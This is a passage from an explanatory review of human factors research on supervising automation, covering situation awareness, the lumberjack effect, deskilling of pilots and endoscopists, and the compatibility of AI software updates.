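| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

The lack of a clear difference in workload seems to contradict the 2014 results, but de Winter's team pooled only drivers' own ratings and included systems that let drivers stop watching the road. Partial automation replaces the work of driving with the work of supervising. In Vasta and Biondi's data, people rated partial automation as less demanding than manual driving only when they had an assigned side task in both conditions.

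The increase in side tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples and isn't statistically significant on real roads. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results for workload and side tasks, but not for gaze. The shift in gaze is therefore their most reliable finding.

But gaze is only indirect evidence about awareness. Vasta and Biondi treated wider side-to-side eye movements as looking away from the road, although a driver who scans widely may be learning more about the traffic. In one of their studies, drivers with partial automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues that help people anticipate what happens next. The finding that drivers looked less at the road ahead and the mirrors, by 0.62 standard deviations, is harder to see as reassuring.

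### The automation conundrum

Endsley turned these concerns into a general claim in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), where she calls it the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less its operators will know about the situation and the less likely they will be to take over successfully. Whether adding more automation has this effect is a question for experiments that compare different systems. The part about reliability is an argument in four steps:

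1. The more reliable the automation is, the less often operators find anything wrong when they check it.
2. They therefore check it less and become less involved in the task.
3. Operators who check less know less about the situation.
4. Operators who know less do worse when they have to take over.

Step 1 follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the controller's tool improves from missing one in 1,000 conflicts to missing one in 10,000, she will encounter a missed conflict about once in 500 shifts instead of once in 50. She may still have other reasons to look at the traffic, such as answering a pilot or handing an aircraft to the next sector.

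The evidence for step 2 is good, within limits. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment on sustained attention in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, adds that operators can lose awareness intentionally or unintentionally, and the drivers who sent emails surely did so by choice.

But people evidently respond to more than how often a system fails. In Parasuraman's experiment, they supervised the automation well when they had no other work. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers took back control when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it alone when it was likely to work. In a survey of owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, those who had owned them longest knew most about the system's limitations.

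Step 3 is the weakest because it fails when operators spend their free attention on the situation, as the convoy drivers did. A controller who no longer searches every pair of aircraft for conflicts could use the time to think about a storm moving towards her sector. Whether she does depends on her other work, her instructions and how interesting she finds the traffic.

Step 4 depends heavily on how the failure happens. Awareness and performance are only weakly correlated on average, so many operators could know little and still take over well. The outcome often depends on how much time they have. De Winter and colleagues describe a study in which automation failed two seconds before a bend, just as a warning sounded, and none of the five drivers stayed on the road. In another study, inattentive drivers who had five or seven seconds' warning avoided a stationary object. Those with five seconds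 were less likely to check their mirrors than those with seven, so they managed without a full picture of the traffic.

But a system can only warn about its own problems if it can detect them. The controller's tool can't detect B's unrecorded detour, so she has to notice the conflict without help. The conundrum applies best to silent failures like this, when operators have other tasks.

Even where all four steps hold, a more reliable system can still be safer overall. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, quotes Endsley's prediction that the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications" for as long as people have to oversee automation. Whether it does depends on how much the automation improves and how much the operator's monitoring declines. If the tool misses a proportion m of conflicts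 and the controller catches a proportion c of those misses, then the proportion that both miss is:

m × (1 − c)

Suppose a controller's old tool misses 1 conflict in 100 and she catches 90 per cent of those misses, so 1 conflict in 1,000 goes undetected. A new tool misses only 1 in 200, but she relies on it more and catches only 70 per cent of its misses. Now 1.5 conflicts in 1,000 go undetected, so the better tool has made the sector more dangerous. If the new tool missed only 1 in 10,000, the sector would be ten times safer than it was with the old tool, even if she caught none of the new tool's misses.

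A modest improvement in reliability is therefore the most worrying kind, because it can lead the controller to check less without preventing enough misses to make up for the lost checking. Average reliability can also mislead, because misses may come in clusters. If a storm sends a dozen aircraft onto detours that nobody has entered into the system, a tool with an excellent record can miss several conflicts within an hour, after that record has given the controller good reason to stop looking for errors.

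## Does more automation mean less awareness when it fails?

A tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft should help an air traffic controller more in routine traffic than one that only points them out. But if it misses a conflict, the controller may recover less well than she would have with the simpler tool. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

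In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate the lumberjack effect with software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. While the software works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate, with less effort. When it fails, they should do worse than surgeons with a less automated version, because they have lost more situation awareness.

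Few researchers dispute that automation helps with routine work, since hardly anyone would install a system that made it worse. They disagree about whether more automation leaves operators less aware when it fails, especially if those operators are trained professionals. Endsley's automation conundrum also concerns reliability, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns how much the automation does. A fair test of the lumberjack effect therefore compares systems that fail equally often.

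### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors published in 2014. They found 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls as the degree of automation rises. They then averaged the correlations.

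| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |

All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the individual experiments agree much less. Of the 11 that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Both experiments that found a rise were by David Kaber and Endsley, including the one in which 30 people had higher awareness when the automation selected among the options. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found that it got worse, and the other four did not.

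The averages for awareness and return-to-manual performance are also close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Onnasch's team used one-sided tests, which can detect only a loss. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for awareness, and neither would be significant.

Another problem with the awareness figure is that it combines SAGAT scores and self-ratings with errors such as following the automation's wrong advice. Counting those errors as lost awareness brings back the circularity that Flach, Dekker and Hollnagel criticized.

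### How to read the correlations

The figures +0.51 and −0.34 don't show how large the benefit and the harm are. They are based on Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions of an experiment two at a time and records only whether the more automated one did better or worse.

Suppose one group of controllers uses a tool that detects conflicts, a second uses one that recommends turns, and a third uses one that sends turns automatically. After the tools miss a conflict, the groups take an average of 20, 21 and 35 seconds to resolve it. Only the third group differs significantly from the others. Onnasch's team would rank the first two as tied and the third as worst.

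The three groups make three pairs. In two of them, the group with more automation did worse, and the remaining pair is a tie. Write C for the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, and D for the number in which it went with worse. Tau is then:

τ = (C − D) ÷ √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance)

τ = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.816

Tau would still be −0.816 if the third group had taken 350 seconds instead of 35, and it would be +0.816 if that group had been faster than the others by any amount. An experiment with only two conditions can only have a tau of +1, 0 or −1, so a tiny but significant difference between two tools can produce a larger tau than a huge difference among three.

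The averages therefore measure how consistently the experiments found effects in the same direction. They can't show whether the benefits of automation outweigh its costs. Onnasch's team used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and they acknowledge that the method may understate some trends. When a real difference isn't statistically significant in a small experiment, it is counted as a tie.

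Tau can also fail to show that an intermediate level of automation is best. Suppose the controllers with recommended turns, the middle condition, had done best and the other two groups had tied. One pair would count for automation and one against, so tau would be zero. Endsley and Kiris had suggested that intermediate automation might be best for keeping people able to take over. Onnasch's team doubted this because they saw the drawbacks increase with each step up in automation, but in this example their statistic would show no relationship despite the middle group's clear advantage.

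### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch's team also claimed that the danger arises when automation goes from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. In six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. The team recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters.

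Their explanation is that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what someone gives them. A controller who chooses B's turn has to think about where B is going, and she still knows this when the tool fails. This fits the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found.

But the −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, whose values for return-to-manual performance are −0.82 and −1.00. The published table has no such value for the other four, which include Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots and Crocoll and Coury's comparison of status information with recommendations. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both of the experiments with values, so the boundary also lacks independent confirmation.

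Awareness fell with more automation (−0.71) in the experiment with a recovery score of −0.82, but it did not change in the one with a score of −1.00. People in that experiment recovered worse with more automation despite no measured loss of awareness, so something else may have slowed them, such as a lack of recent practice.

The two experiments also strongly influence the overall result. Without them, the average correlation for return-to-manual performance weakens from −0.34 to about −0.17 across the remaining seven. To establish a boundary, researchers would also have to show that crossing it does more harm than an equally large step elsewhere, and they can't show this if they have only ranked the systems.

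Designers can still reasonably suspect that handing over decisions is riskier than handing over calculations. But they shouldn't treat the line between analysis and action selection as a measured threshold below which automation is safe.

### Nuclear operators who showed no loss

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, questioned whether these findings apply to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a task set in the future that their expertise only partly matched. The remaining two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

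Three of the four experiments measured awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it. Only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect either. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the evidence might support predictions about simple laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not about complex work.

Endsley replied in 2024 that these experiments were too small to show much. One had six participants, another had three in each condition, and the third had 20 controllers using a conflict-detection aid. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). She is right that scoring such results as zero hides their direction. But this trend is weak support for the lumberjack effect, and evidence from professionals is still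 lacking.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire plant's operation. Eight crews of three followed test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system, with help from a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure. In every scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed.

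Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. They concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems", a statement their critics quote.

The operators themselves were less positive. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that ratings of cooperation with the automation and of out-of-the-loop problems both changed significantly with the degree of automation. The ratings of out-of-the-loop problems supported the lumberjack effect.

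Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not.
- The awareness measure tested general knowledge of the plant.
- Eight crews were too few to show that there was no effect.
- The researchers gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings.
- They did not measure routine performance, so they could not test a trade-off.

The objection about awareness is strong. After each scenario, operators judged whether each of eight plant measurements was important. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that the crew may have worked out what went wrong by the end of a scenario, so their answers may not reflect what they knew when it happened. Similarly, our controller could say that the altitudes of A and B were important after an alarm alerted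 her that they were too close.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that no awareness measure has been properly validated for this kind of work. In the slides, they add that their own measure responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. The measure therefore picks up something, but that may not be knowledge of the plant's current state. This makes the reported gain in awareness doubtful, but it is not evidence that awareness fell.

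The small number of crews matters most for the finding that performance did not get worse. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between no loss and a moderate one. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that similar methods had detected expected effects in the same laboratory, but those effects may have been larger.

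The ratings deserve some weight because experienced operators may notice problems that a short test doesn't reveal. However, a controller can dislike a tool and still know exactly where her traffic is. The lack of a measure of routine performance is a less serious problem. Researchers need that measure to test the whole trade-off, but not to find out whether more automation makes recovery worse.

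In an earlier experiment with a procedure system, Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They all worked alone and could choose not to use the system. The reported statistics imply that only about six people took part.

In an exploratory 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases. Experts examined these cases, and the researchers reported that the losses they had expected were absent.

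Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone can rank automation in real workplaces. Experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as high or low in automation, and they tried to reproduce the classification from how often and how long the plant's automatic devices were active. They could get almost any result by changing the formula. They also cite several airlines that adopted numbered levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and autothrottle on and off in many combinations.

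These are good reasons not to rank whole cockpits or control rooms, but they are weaker objections to comparing versions of a single tool, as the nuclear experiment did with its procedure system.

### What counts as an automation failure

An engine fault on aircraft B is an emergency, but the controller's conflict tool still works and may help her deal with it. Similarly, a crew with a working procedure system might cope better with a stuck valve when the system does more. Wickens and colleagues argue that the nuclear experiment tested this kind of situation. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop, recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical.

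Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly, as a breakdown of the support system alone, or so broadly that it covers any misunderstanding by the operator. They propose three categories, which apply to the controller as follows:

- **Elementary failure:** the conflict tool loses power or has a programming error.
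- **Systemic failure:** the tool works as designed, but it has B's old route because nobody has entered the detour.
- **Interaction breakdown:** the tool has switched to a mode that checks only some of the traffic, and its display doesn't make this clear.

They treat human and organisational mistakes, such as poor training, separately.

The detour shows why the narrow definition is inadequate, since the controller gets no warning even though nothing has broken. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue that what matters to operators is whether the automation does its job, so any loss of support counts as a failure. In their example, a Boeing 737 MAX lost cabin pressure when a panel came off. A device automatically opened the cockpit door, as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

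This wider definition doesn't settle the argument about the nuclear experiment. If the procedure system treated a step as complete while the valve was still open, the crew had lost some of the support they relied on. If it showed the valve's true position and guided them correctly, only the plant had failed. Endsley sides with Jamieson and Skraaning in accepting the stuck valve as typical of many automation failures, although she agrees with most of the other objections.

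Other researchers have questioned whether any single definition would be useful. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou worries that labels affect who gets blamed. Investigators who call the missed detour an automation failure may look at the software and ignore the organisation that never tested it with unrecorded detours, while those who call it a human performance problem may look only at the controller. Chiou would allow several labels for one event. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the display shows people about the automation, including when the automation works as designed.

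Endsley objects to the categories mainly because nobody has shown that people respond differently to each one. If a controller takes just as long to notice a missing warning whether a power cut or an old route caused it, the distinction may help engineers but won't predict the controller's performance.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of failure matters. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment in which teams took photographs from a simulated drone. When a display lost location data, people worked around it by passing information to each other. When a supposedly intelligent teammate failed, they kept repeating their requests or gave up and moved on. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did. The experiment did not compare Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, but it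 shows that people can react very differently to two failures that both deprive them of help.

In their reply to the commentaries, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the categories need this kind of evidence and say they are studying systemic failures in nuclear simulators. They also cite a review of driving experiments, only two of which used such failures. This gap is serious because a systemic failure like the detour gives the operator no signal to act.

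Endsley also argues that real accidents make up for the shortage of experiments on experts. In a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, she classifies 58 per cent as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. This shows that professionals have these problems too. But the list leaves out the flights that automation kept safe and doesn't compare similar crews with more and less automation, so it can't show that a higher degree of automation made recovery worse.

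Endsley says the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few experiments that don't find it don't refute it. This is true, but for the same reason, a few experiments that do find it are only limited evidence for it. If the effect depends on competing tasks, displays and training, as she suggests, its defenders need to say in advance when it should appear, or they can explain away any result.

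### A larger experiment with students

A more recent experiment avoids two of the problems with the nuclear study. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task in which the support itself failed. Half had a tool that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. They had to work out which pairs would come within 5 nautical miles of each other and then intervene. The other half had a tool that resolved conflicts by having one aircraft climb.

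Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with ten conflicts in each. Both tools handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, so both were 80 per cent reliable. The scenarios also included 18 near-misses, in which two aircraft came close but stayed far enough apart.

Students with the more automated tool took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of those conflicts they resolved. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.6 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds. The delay would matter little if the controller had nearly five minutes before A and B came too close, but it could matter a great deal if she noticed them late.

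This is good evidence that recovery can be slower with more automation, at least among students. It doesn't show that lost awareness is the reason, because Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure awareness. The difference could also come from practice, since students with the highlighting tool had to resolve all 30 conflicts themselves, while those with the other tool had to resolve only six.

The students with the highlighting tool also intervened more often when aircraft weren't in conflict. They may have been quicker partly because they were more willing to act on a suspicion. In a real sector, unnecessary instructions take up the controller's time and disturb other traffic.

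Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on ten-point scales. Trust was much higher with the more automated tool, by 0.95 standard deviations. Workload and engagement tended to be lower, but not clearly so, and fatigue was about the same.

Griffiths and colleagues then looked at whether changes in these ratings predicted how well each student handled the next failure. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 75 per cent of missed conflicts would then resolve about 63 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40. Students who were more tired than others also did worse.

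A one-point rise in trust, by contrast, multiplied the odds by 1.36. This is surprising if trust makes people complacent. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students became better at predicting what the automation would do. But in their previous experiment, with 102 students and the same conflict-resolving tool, students took longer to recover after their trust rose, especially if they trusted the tool more than others did. The new experiment did not reproduce that result, so it is too early to treat either high or low trust as a warning sign.

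The workload result is easier to reconcile with other research. People in this study missed more when they felt busier, much as competing tasks led people to miss failures in Parasuraman's flight task. Some researchers instead expect highly automated work to harm recovery by leaving people with too little to do. The relationships between ratings and recovery were similar for both tools, so they don't explain why the more automated tool led to slower responses.

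### When the trade is worth making

More automation could still be the better choice even if it always made recovery worse. That depends on how often the automation fails and on the size of its benefits and harms, which the rank correlations don't measure.

Suppose the controller can have either of two tools, and both fail on a proportion p of conflicts. When they work, the more automated tool brings an extra benefit b. When they fail, it brings an extra cost c, measured in the same units. The average gain per conflict from choosing the more automated tool is:

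(1 − p) × b − p × c

This is positive when b is greater than p × (b + c), so the more automated tool is worth having when:

p < b ÷ (b + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure probability. It is one half if the benefit and the loss are equal, and one in ten if the loss is nine times the benefit.

In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, p was 0.2 and the extra delay after a failure was 12.1 seconds. If delay were all that mattered, the more automated tool would need to save about 3 seconds on each conflict it handled correctly to make up for that delay, because 0.8 × 3 is about 0.2 × 12.1. The researchers did not measure routine conflict detection, so we can't tell from their results whether the tool saved that much. A tool that both finds and resolves conflicts could plausibly save more than 3 seconds on each one.

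But a second's delay matters more than a second of saved work when two aircraft are converging. If we judge the extra harm from a failure to be 1,000 times the routine benefit, the break-even probability of failure is 1 in 1,001. A tool that misses one conflict in 10,000 would then be a good choice, and one that misses one in five would be a very bad one. People who agree on every experimental result could still disagree about which tool to install because they weigh the harm differently.

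The correlations from the 2014 meta-analysis can't replace b and c in the formula because neither measures the size of an effect. Using 0.51 and 0.34 would give a meaningless break-even probability of 0.6, which would justify a tool that fails more often than it works.

The formula also treats the extra time an operator needs when the automation fails as fixed, although Endsley's conundrum implies that it may grow as failures become rarer. It depends on who has to take over, too. The students in the 2025 experiment had resolved conflicts by hand for half an hour just before they started using the automation. A controller whose tool has resolved conflicts for her for years may need much more than an extra 12 seconds.

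## What years of assisted work do to skill and mental models

A controller who comes back from a break can rebuild her situation model in a few minutes because she still has the mental model she builds it from. Years of letting software find the conflicts could damage the mental model itself. She might come to believe, like the trainee, that crossing aircraft are closest when the first one reaches the crossing point. She could then study the screen at length and still fail to separate a pair that will pass 4.2 miles apart.

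Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew the same distinction for industrial plant operators. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions they would need later, rather than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation hasn't had time to do this. But arriving early only helps people who already know how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge expected automation to weaken that knowledge too.

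### What the operator is kept for

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean roughly a solution that increases the problem, as *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) puts it. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, including many of the abnormal cases. These call for more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that used to maintain that skill.

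Timing is the first part of physical skill to decline. Experienced operators move a plant to a new output with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, experienced operators may control the plant like beginners. They then also have trouble diagnosing problems, because they can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

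People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, so unused knowledge fades. Knowledge also develops only through use and feedback, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Most of this argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and its assumption that watching automation provides no practice may be wrong. A pilot who predicts each turn before the autopilot makes it, then checks the result against a chart, is using much of the knowledge needed to fly the route manually.

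### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along its route.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which way to steer, and then by hand with only the basic instruments. Errors during the arrival and the approach to landing did not differ significantly between these conditions, although a study of 16 pilots would detect only large differences. Only two of the pilots ever practised on the basic instruments alone. Less automation helped when they had to abandon the landing and climb away. They missed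 12 of 32 speed targets with the steering display and 2 of 32 without it.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
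| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot finished without a serious navigation error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Those steps build a situation model. Casner told Inside Science that keeping this model up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

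The experimenters also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed that far, as did 7 of the 11 who did. In the last test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the rest.

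However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without computers. The pilots may have forgotten how to navigate by beacon, or some may never have been very good at it. Better evidence of forgetting comes from an experiment published in 1971, which Casner and colleagues took as their model. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their physical skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

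Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots who thought more about unrelated matters made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the computer's work, so their skills had faded. But the researchers measured thoughts and errors in the same session, so inattention that day could have caused the errors even if the pilots' skills were intact. With so few pilots, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83.

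### Endoscopists without AI

A recent comparison from before and after automation comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, which raises this rate on average.

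Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The software switched on automatically for some days and off for others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

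Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards on days without it. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. These differences don't explain the drop. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 per cent in the raw figures (odds ratio 0.73) and by 31 per cent after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

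Other explanations remain possible because every centre received the software, leaving no comparison group of doctors without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists season, changes in the mix of patients and trends over time as possibilities. The records also give no reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

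Even if the software caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over nearly 28 years on average. They may instead have begun to search less widely because they were used to the software marking growths for them. In one eye-tracking study, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor with that habit would miss adenomas that she could still recognise if she saw them.

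A trial in Norway tested whether any loss of skill lasts (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than at least one adenoma.

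| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and been unlikely to become dependent on it.

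Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, lasting only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. This would fit a change in viewing habits better than a loss of knowledge. But the Norwegian doctors did not alternate, so the trial can't show whether they would have declined and then recovered. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not fall, though doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which might have hidden some loss.

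### Skills that people never learn

Suppose one air traffic controller separated traffic by hand for ten years before she got a conflict-detection tool, and a younger colleague has used the tool since his first day. On a test, both fail to separate two aircraft that will pass 4.2 miles apart. She has forgotten something about crossing aircraft that he may never have learned, so she would need a refresher and he would need basic training.

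Researchers need a measurement from before the automation to show that someone has lost a skill. They can test whether automation prevented people from learning it by comparing those who trained with and without support, with neither group using support during the test. Casner and colleagues studied pilots who had all trained in the older methods, and warn that their findings on hand-flying may not apply if future pilots get less of this training.

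The less experienced doctors in Norway show how support can improve performance without teaching much. They found more polyps while the software was on, but afterwards they were not clearly better than before. The 36.3 per cent in the table looks like a lasting gain only because three of the seven doctors did very few examinations in the last period. After adjustment for who did the examinations, the odds ratio is 1.03.

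Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, they compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and concluded that training with AI had improved their later work. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

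How much people learn from decision support probably depends on how much thinking it leaves to them. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. A trainee looking for polyps gets much more feedback on her own search if the software shows its marks after she has looked rather than before.

### When an update moves the errors

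A person's mental model can also become outdated even if they have forgotten nothing. People who work with decision support learn when it tends to be wrong, but the next version may be wrong in different situations.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. The software is 95 per cent accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on these patients.

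Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. The old version made all its errors on younger patients, and the new one makes all its errors on elderly patients. The doctor accepts every prediction about elderly patients. She checks every prediction about younger patients, catches four in five errors and adds none of her own.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors on younger patients | 50 | 0 |
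| Software errors on elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 40 | 0 |
| Errors left in the final decisions | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the software | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 99% | 98% |

After the update, the software makes fewer than half as many errors, but twice as many get past the doctor. She checks as many predictions as she used to, so she has not become complacent, but she is now checking those for the wrong patients. If somebody told her about the change and she moved her checks to elderly patients, only 4 errors would get through and the update would be a clear improvement.

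Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is wrong about 20 of them, so the score is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98. The score is high even though the update doubled the errors in the doctor's decisions. It treats all new errors alike, whereas the harm comes from errors in cases that the user no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which an update is compatible with a particular user if it makes no new errors in the cases where she trusts the software. But a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out what each of them trusts.

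They tested the idea on people recruited online, who played a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Players judged 150 objects in sequence. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the object checked perfectly and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to discover which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

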